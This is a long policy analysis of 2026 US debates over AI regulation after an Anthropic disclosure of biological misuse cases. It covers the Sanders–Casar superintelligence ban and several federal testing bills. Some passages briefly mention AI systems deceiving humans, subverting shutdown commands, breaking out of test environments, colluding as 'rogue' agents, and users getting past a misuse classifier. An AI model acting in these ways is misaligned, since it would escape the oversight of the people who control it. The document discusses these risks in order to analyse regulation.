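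The industry did not agree on a remedy either. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those talks. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. A bill acceptable to both OpenAI and Cantwell would have had to resolve most of the disagreements among supporters of regulation, and it would still have needed Trump's signature.

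### Trump's position, and the argument about China

President Trump rejected the warnings on 13 September, two days after the executives began calling for restraint. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He blamed "negative forces" for bringing up things he said would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel", Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

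In one part of that post, Trump made a real argument against new law, writing that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He had used such power against Anthropic more than once that year. In February his administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

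The Commerce Department's June order is more relevant to the five cases, because foreign access to American models is central to the disclosure. The order required Anthropic to get US approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The government did this without a new act of Congress, so Trump was right that its existing powers are quite broad.

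But using powers this way is no substitute for a rule. The order applied to two models from one company, and neither was involved in any of the five cases. A president can also drop such an order as quickly as he issued it. Trump told Axios (2026) in June that he might have considered Anthropic a threat to national security a week earlier, but no longer did. A developer could not plan its safeguards around an order that could change so quickly, and other developers had no similar duty. Hawley, who supports federal testing, said he was glad the administration was already doing some of this work informally, but wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

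Johnson objected that the companies do not need a law to be careful. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, adding that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had similarly argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without using Washington to slow their competitors too. Johnson did not rule out a law, saying he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but he wanted the heads of the companies to meet Trump and congressional leaders first.

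Sacks has a point about consistency, since a company that warns of extinction while building stronger models should be able to explain why it continues. But his answer does not work well for misuse. The platform in the chikungunya case was set up to pass refused requests to other companies' models, so restraint by one company mostly affects which company's model answers. Also, if Amodei is right that some forms of coordination would break antitrust law, the companies need the government's help to do what Johnson suggests.

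On Tuesday 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. Xi Jinping, China's president, was due in Washington for a state visit that week.

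Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from the Chinese Communist Party, saw the visit as an opportunity. On 23 September he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. But when the American executives called for a slowdown, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry had criticised "fear-mongering" and said it would disrupt the governance of AI worldwide.

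The race with China is a stronger argument against a pause than against checks on biological misuse. If American companies stopped training new models while Chinese companies continued, the American lead would shrink. A rule that made companies verify who is using Claude for virology would barely affect how fast they can build the next model. It might drive some customers to foreign models with fewer restrictions, but that is a reason to want the common standard Khanna proposed, which would leave fewer permissive models to switch to. Compliance would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre more easily than they can check which questions a model refuses to answer.

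### Whether Anthropic gained from the alarm

Basu reports that some of Trump's allies, including venture capitalists, saw the warnings as a cynical ploy by the leading companies to obtain rules that would protect their position. Sacks had made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, while he was still at the White House. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes him as writing that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a few large firms in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit.

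Anthropic's stock market plans revived the charge. In early October 2026, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei accusing him of an "alarmist approach" to AI before the company's share sale. He called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

Amodei had answered Sacks's original criticism in a long blog post. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that he objected to "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policy positions and pointed to areas where the company agreed with the administration. He cited its public praise for executive orders meant to make the United States more competitive. He answered the suggestion that Anthropic was hostile to Trump's policies better than he answered the question of who benefits from regulation. Searches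 turn up no direct reply from the company when the accusation returned in September 2026, though Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work in its offices may have been an indirect one.

The charge has some basis. If Congress required the user verification that Anthropic recommends, a large company could pay for it more easily than a small one. A company that warns that its product might be dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful.

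It is a weak explanation for why Anthropic published the disclosure, though. A classifier that misses things it should block and banned customers who keep coming back are strange things to advertise before a share sale. The bird flu researcher used some of Anthropic's weakest models, which does little to impress investors. The timing was also less convenient than it looks, because Anthropic was already publishing such reports in 2025 and probably could not have put together one this long in the two days after Coxon's post.

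Trump himself raised a difficulty for the theory. In his post calling the danger a hoax, he asked when anyone had seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to ridicule them, but if he was right that regulation could bankrupt them, it is hard to see what they stood to gain by calling for it. The alarm also set back at least one company, OpenAI. Altman told Fortune that it would not go public that year, partly because of concern about the safety of the latest models.

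Another criticism does not depend on anyone's motives. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, the Semafor columnist Albergotti (2026) argued that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss other real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. This criticism could also apply to the reaction to the five cases. They were the most concrete evidence of possible AI misuse in biology that any company had published, but within days the argument in Washington was mainly about whether AI would destroy humanity.

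## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligent AI

Fear of losing control of AI also motivates the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar were preparing when Anthropic published the disclosure. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people, pause development of the most advanced systems below that level, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide how work could resume. Whether the bill would have affected the five cases depends largely on how broadly a court or regulator read its clause on biological weapons.

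Sanders had already proposed a pause in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. He and Casar announced the superintelligence bill on 3 September, a week before the disclosure. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Sanders introduced it that day, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that he had not yet released the full text. During the week of the disclosure, the public had only a press release and a one-page summary. The sponsors published the text on 23 September, when Roll Call reported that the bill still had no number. It later became S. 5493 in the Senate.

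### How the definition changed

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, gives two tests for superintelligence. A system meets the first if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It meets the second if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system that met either test would be illegal to develop or deploy, so an entirely obedient system could still be illegal because of its general ability.

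The text of 23 September has a narrower test of general ability. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, rather than just match it.

The change matters because many AI companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can reason about as well as a person. The bill as summarized in September would have banned AGI and anything more capable. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill as first described would have outlawed Astra.

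Even the narrower version requires deciding which people to compare a system with. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks and still lose to specialists at nearly all of them. The choice of tasks matters too, since a list of office jobs would give a different result from one that included plumbing and nursing.

| | As announced on 3 September | As introduced on 23 September |
|---|---|---|
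| General ability | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks |
| Threat to humanity | Can plan and execute humanity's disempowerment | Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Dangerous abilities named | Subverting shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks | Six "precursor characteristics", including help with designing weapons |
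| What the pause covers | "Advanced AI", with no size given | Systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations |

### The precursor clause

The part of the bill most relevant to the disclosure is its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Casar told reporters that the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

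A system with any one of these traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, and deployment includes a company's internal use. Because one trait is enough, the superintelligence clause could apply to a system that is far from superintelligent.

Help with weapons is an odd item on a list of precursors to superintelligence. A system that speeds up AI research could plausibly lead to superintelligence by helping to build its own successor, but one that helps a chemist design a nerve agent is dangerous whether or not anything smarter follows. The sponsors may have wanted to ban such help and put it in the most convenient place. A court might still use the heading to interpret the item narrowly, reasoning that Congress was concerned with steps towards superintelligence, not ordinary misuse.

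The one-page summary of 3 September does not mention weapons uplift, but the bill text released 13 days after the disclosure does. There is little evidence that the five cases persuaded the sponsors to add it. The summary introduces its two dangerous abilities with the word "like", so they were examples. The bill text also includes deception and the automation of AI research, which are missing from the summary and which the disclosure gave the sponsors no particular reason to add. The sponsors had more likely already drafted or planned these details and left them out of the one-page summary. Only an earlier draft of the bill could show which explanation is right.

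Before the disclosure, the sponsors were already worried about AI-assisted bioweapons. In their 3 September release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office wrote that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and that this showed AI could help develop bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. The disclosure supported this concern, although it described working scientists with mostly medical aims and no new weapon.

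### The pause and the new department

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. Stan reports that it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act sets the same threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, slightly above that level. By late 2026 it would cover far more than the few frontier models.

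The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, developers and sellers of advanced AI would each need a federal charter. Developers would have to submit a plan before starting work on a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of AI experts would advise the department on scientific and technical questions.

The bill ties the end of the pause to staffing the new regulator. Presidents who dislike regulation can normally weaken an agency by leaving its posts empty, but under this bill empty posts would prolong the pause, so a president who opposed the law would have to fill them quickly. A president who wanted a longer pause could prolong it by not nominating anyone. New agencies also tend to start slowly. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm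 a director until July 2013.

The department would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of those capabilities. The sponsors want any superintelligence destroyed under supervision. A developer whose model showed a precursor trait might therefore be able to keep the model by removing the trait, but it would be breaking the law until then.

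This may not work well for biology. A developer can leave virology papers out of a model's training data, or train the model to refuse certain questions, but neither method separates good uses from bad ones very well. In the orthopoxvirus case, for example, weakening a virus and strengthening it take the same knowledge of its genes, so a model without that knowledge could not help with either. Users lose almost nothing when a model can't subvert a shutdown command, but removing expertise in viral genetics would take a useful tool away from people who develop vaccines.

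### Prison and dissolution

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. California's maximum penalty is far lighter, at $1 million per violation.

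A penalty this severe is likely to make the largest companies careful, but it could also make prosecutors hesitate. In 2002 a criminal conviction destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, and tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Since then, American prosecutors have often preferred settlements when a trial might put a large company out of business. Without fines and orders short of dissolution, the department might have few realistic ways to respond to a moderately serious violation.

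Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. The objection has some force because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a researcher who expected a model to stay below the limit could be wrong. But a law that punished only intentional violations would be nearly useless, since no company sets out to build a model that helps with bioweapons, and that ability is a side effect of making a model generally capable.

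The Sanders–Casar bill's recklessness standard could also discourage candid testing. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it treats Opus 5 as past CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. Under the bill, a prosecutor could quote that sentence as proof that the company knew the risk. Lawyers would probably advise developers to test less, or at least to write less down. The bill would need to protect candid testing, or the department's own monitoring would have to be good enough to replace it.

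### Would the bill have covered the models in the five cases?

Suppose Congress had passed the bill in its final form and it had taken effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. Anthropic identifies the models in only two of the five cases. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the orthopoxvirus applicant used Opus 5.

None of these models was superintelligent as most people would use the word. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 come from the smaller, cheaper classes of Claude model. Opus 5 is much stronger, and some might argue that it outperforms an average person at most computer tasks, but Anthropic placed it below CB-2, its threshold for replacing leading specialists. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that any of the three could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

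The pause would have affected the orthopoxvirus case but not the bird flu case. The bird flu researcher could have exchanged the same thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because both came out in 2025 and a pause on developing new systems does not withdraw old ones. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, when a new Cabinet department would almost certainly not have been running yet, so the pause would still have barred Anthropic from finishing the model. The orthopoxvirus applicant would have had to use an older model, which might have written a weaker grant application or taken more than an hour.

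The precursor clause is harder to apply. Opus 5 seems to meet the weapons item if "uplift" means roughly what Anthropic means by CB-1. However, the item as Casar described it covers designing weapons, whereas CB-1 covers making and using known ones. CB-2, which covers new weapons, is a closer match, and Opus 5 falls short of it. A regulator could still argue that working out how to produce and release a known agent is part of designing a weapon. Both readings are reasonable, and that ambiguity is a serious defect in a clause that carries a 20-year prison sentence.

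The weapons item probably does not apply to the bird flu models, because Anthropic found that even the stronger Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of helping experts. But a literal reading of the deception item, "the capacity to deceive humans," would ban even Haiku 4.5, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

On a literal reading, the bill would have kept Claude out of all five cases by making it unavailable to everyone, including hospitals, students and software companies as well as the virologists. American competitors would have had to withdraw similar models, so the chikungunya platform would have had fewer places to send refused requests, though it could still have used foreign models. On a narrower reading, the bill would have changed only the orthopoxvirus case, and only slightly.

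The two readings produce such different results because the bill addresses future systems, while the five cases involved misuse of existing ones. The bill is meant to prevent the creation of a system that nobody can control. In the five cases, Anthropic had trouble determining who the users were and why they wanted help, and keeping banned users from returning. Outlawing the next model would solve none of these problems, and the bird flu case shows that a researcher can do weeks of troubling work with models well behind the frontier.

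### What the sponsors could reply

Casar and Sanders could reasonably answer that the five cases support their position by showing that policing users works poorly. Banned customers returned by other routes, and the classifier mostly let the toxin and venom work through. If a company cannot control who uses a dangerous ability, it is safest to intervene before the ability exists. Anthropic also gives an assurance about its 2025 models that it does not give about its current ones, and a pause in 2025 would have preserved that assurance.

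This is a good argument about where the technology is heading. It also fits how the law usually treats very dangerous things, since governments do not let companies sell enriched uranium and then monitor the customers. It works less well as a defence of the permanent ban, because a model could give an expert serious help with a pathogen long before it surpassed people in most tasks. The weapons clause, the pause and the approval process would provide nearly all of the bill's protection against biological misuse, and Congress could enact them without deciding anything about superintelligence.

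The department could also use its approval power to address these cases, for example by letting a company release a model with strong biology skills only if the company checked the identity of users who wanted them. The bill would leave such conditions to the department, so its effect on biological misuse would depend on rules that had not been written.

### Is the bill too broad?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill within hours of the announcement, even though he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objected that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also called the bill naive about how hard it is to compare AI with people, and thought authoritarians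 could exploit its vagueness.

Marcus was responding to the summary, and the sponsors later dropped the word "match", which addressed a small part of his complaint. His larger objection still applies to the final text. He preferred a condition proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety. Under it, developers could build more powerful general systems only if they showed a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. This would give companies a standard to meet and a reason to fund the research needed to meet it. Under the permanent ban, a company that solved the problem of control would still need Congress to change the law.

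A supporter of the ban could answer that this is as it should be. If superintelligence might end human civilisation, elected representatives should decide whether to build it, rather than an agency that the industry had learned to influence. Congress's slowness is also less of a drawback when a mistake cannot be reversed. Marcus's condition still seems better suited to biological risks, because it requires evidence about what a system does and how its developer controls it, and both can improve.

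Reason focuses on the bill's effect on existing products. In the release accompanying the bill, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That is almost exactly the first precursor on their list, so by their own account the bill would ban models that people already use. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". The bill could ban existing models without pausing all AI if it covered the leading models but not smaller ones, but the sponsors have not said where they think the line falls. If the precursor clause already outlaws the most capable models, the pause and the charters would have little left to regulate at the top of the market.

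Marcus also thinks the bill focuses too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on existing ones, and quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen making the same complaint. The weapons clause partly addresses this complaint, though Marcus could not have known about the clause on 3 September.

### The cost to medicine

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that the ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence would give up benefits that nobody can estimate, from systems that do not exist. The loss from its pause is more definite, because the pause would delay the next general-purpose models and whatever help they would give to drug research.

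Casar's promise of medical breakthroughs is plausible under the pause. Researchers have trained many specialised biology models, including some that predict protein structures, with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so development of these could continue. The precursor clause is a greater threat to such models. If it applies regardless of size, as its wording suggests, a model that is good at redesigning proteins could be illegal because someone might use it to redesign a toxin.

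In the venom case, a rule that removed the tool would have stopped the researcher, along with every laboratory using it for ordinary research on medicines from venom. ITIF's objection is strongest in cases like this, which are also where the bill would do most to prevent misuse. Exempting verified medical researchers would limit the harm to research, but the sponsors would then be regulating users, as Anthropic recommends.

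### Pausing without China

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The US pause would begin immediately, even without an international agreement.

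Sanders answered the objection with a Cold War comparison, telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev" and agree on a nuclear treaty. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported the remark during the week of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The comparison is a useful reply to people who think rivals can never agree, but it does not support pausing first. Reagan kept deploying missiles in Europe until he and Gorbachev agreed that both sides would destroy theirs, with inspectors verifying that they did.

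The sponsors could make better use of Trump's claim at the United Nations that the United States is far ahead of China. If that is true, the country could pause for some time without losing its lead, and doing so would show China that the offer to negotiate is serious. This argument weakens the longer the pause lasts, and the bill sets no maximum length. A time limit, or a provision letting Congress end the pause if China continued development, would answer much of the objection about China.

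A pause by one country could also make biological misuse harder to detect. Most of the users in the five cases were in places Anthropic does not serve, and they went to considerable trouble to reach an American model, presumably because it was better than what they could get at home. As foreign developers caught up, these users would have less reason to use American models. If they switched, American companies would have no chance to notice what they were doing.

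Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called in early September for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi. When the bill's text came out, he said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse the ban. His group believes "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. His refusal is a worse sign for the bill than industry opposition, because his organisation shares the sponsors' fear. The sponsors could point out that the measured approaches of the past few years had produced almost no federal law.

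### Support and prospects

Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, saw a chance of both great success and disaster, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Neither mentioned biological weapons in the statements Cappelletti quotes.

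Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. He also saw it as a sign of where progressive Democrats were heading before the midterm elections and the 2028 presidential race. Even if the bill fails, it could help its sponsors by giving other politicians a position to adopt or oppose.

By November Casar was considering a narrower bill. He wrote "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A day earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against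 recursive self-improvement would be a major priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans.

Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But Reason found that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so a short bill would have to supply a definition. A short bill that dealt only with AI building better AI would also have even less to do with the disclosure, because it would omit the weapons clause, the only part of the larger bill that explicitly mentions biology.

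Sanders and Casar were still promoting the full bill at the beginning of December. When Dario Amodei proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, Casar responded that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill had not become law, and it will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could define "uplift" in the new version.

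## Bills for federal testing and approval of AI models

The main alternative to banning superintelligence is a federal regulator that tests frontier models and can stop the release of dangerous ones. Members of Congress had put forward three proposals for such a regulator by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

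All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Under any of them, companies could keep building more capable AI as long as the regulator did not object.

### Bills that came before the disclosure

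The idea dates back to at least December 2024, 21 months before the disclosure, when Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, and four other senators introduced S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have placed the office in the Commerce Department and had it review frontier models for their potential to help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

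In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already employs scientists with security clearances. A year later the two senators were still pressing for a vote on federal testing.

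The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft bill that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a proposal for which Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism. Days before the draft's release, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

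On 23 July Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the oversight part as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Early on the morning of 10 September, before the disclosure, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as soon as the following week. The negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. But on 15 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce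 an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills.

### How the SAFE AI Act would test a model

The SAFE AI Act has the most demanding process of the three and applies to frontier developers. The July version of FRONTIER offers one definition of that group. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later substantial modifications. Developers that spent more on AI over the previous 36 months fall into higher tiers. California's law uses revenue instead, so a start-up that spends heavily on AI but has no revenue yet could avoid that law's heaviest duties and still face FRONTIER's.

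A threshold this high leaves out most of the specialised biological models that worry Tom Inglesby.

Government evaluators working inside a covered developer would test each new model before the company used it internally or released it, because an AI agent can cause damage before any customer has access to it.

The evaluators would compare the results with government safety standards. For biology, they could begin with uplift trials like Anthropic's. Government tests might be better informed than company tests because officials can use classified knowledge, unavailable to most AI developers, about which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

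A model that failed to meet the standards could not go into use, and the Commerce Secretary could block any release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Deciding what to test would be difficult. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known weapons, but sells the model with a classifier that is supposed to prevent such help. Evaluators might have to block Opus 5 if they tested it without the classifier, but they would probably pass the version customers get as long as the classifier withstood determined attempts to get around it.

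Testing each model both without safeguards and as a finished product makes the most sense. The first test shows how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights, and the second shows what an ordinary user can obtain. A regulator that blocked models based on the first test alone would keep some useful and reasonably safe products off the market.

Developers would still have duties after releasing a model. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger".

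The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing unit for testing AI, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

### The three proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
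|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval | Model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Biological weapons | July version counts help with them as a catastrophic risk | No specific clause reported | No specific clause reported |
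| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start | No date reported | No date reported | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| Backers | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status in early December 2026 | Summary published 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Draft text published 2 December |

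MONITOR and SAFE differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. MONITOR's licensing system keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, so an understaffed office would delay every release. SAFE lets the Commerce Secretary block a model. A secretary who disliked regulation could decline to use that power, although the model would still have to meet the standards. MONITOR's default is safer for a danger like a pandemic, but it also gives the government more power over companies it dislikes, which is a concern after the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year.

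Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. They report that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Trump had called for no guardrail other than himself, but his officials were building something close to the system in these bills. A law would make it harder for him or a later president to drop that system.

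The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the clearest text on biology. Its July version uses the same figures as California to define catastrophic risk. Its list of causes includes help a model provides "in the development or release of" a biological weapon, while California's list mentions creation and release. "Development" might also cover the research a weapon maker does before there is anything to release.

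None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In July, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of FRONTIER, praised the bill for replacing fifty different state regimes with uniform standards, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The revised version may have lost some support by keeping state laws. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revised bill.

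The sponsors of these proposals do not appear to have cited the disclosure. Trahan and Obernolte introduced FRONTIER seven weeks before it. When announcing SAFE's outline in November, Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments" and hack other companies, while Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings. Three days after the disclosure, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for legislation because of warnings from the industry and "rogue collusive AI agents".

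Outside groups gave similar reasons. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked senators for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), cites several whistleblowers and the summer's incidents with AI agents. Romney's 2024 bill, which was about weapons, fits the disclosure better than the reasons given for the 2026 bills do.

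SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. Any bill not passed by 3 January expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Democratic control should make hearings and votes easier to get, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Even if SAFE became law in January 2027, most of it would not apply until the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

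### Can anyone do the tests?

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private evaluators, who can pay more than the government and hire faster but could come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Congress could reduce this risk by having the regulator assign evaluators and collect the fees.

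Government evaluators avoid that conflict but have others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and rotates them to keep them from growing too close to the staff. SAFE's embedded evaluators would need similar rules, particularly because AI companies would want to hire them.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the regulator pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. The July bill omitted both provisions and gave nearly all its responsibilities to a new under secretary. The post also gives a pessimistic view of CAISI, which had recently lost senior people and which SAFE would rely on heavily.

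Good tests may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods nobody has developed. The same objection applies to biological testing under these bills. Anthropic's outside reviewers had already asked for better tests of how much a model helps experts. A regulator could spend its first year writing a standard and still have no reliable way to tell whether a model meets it.

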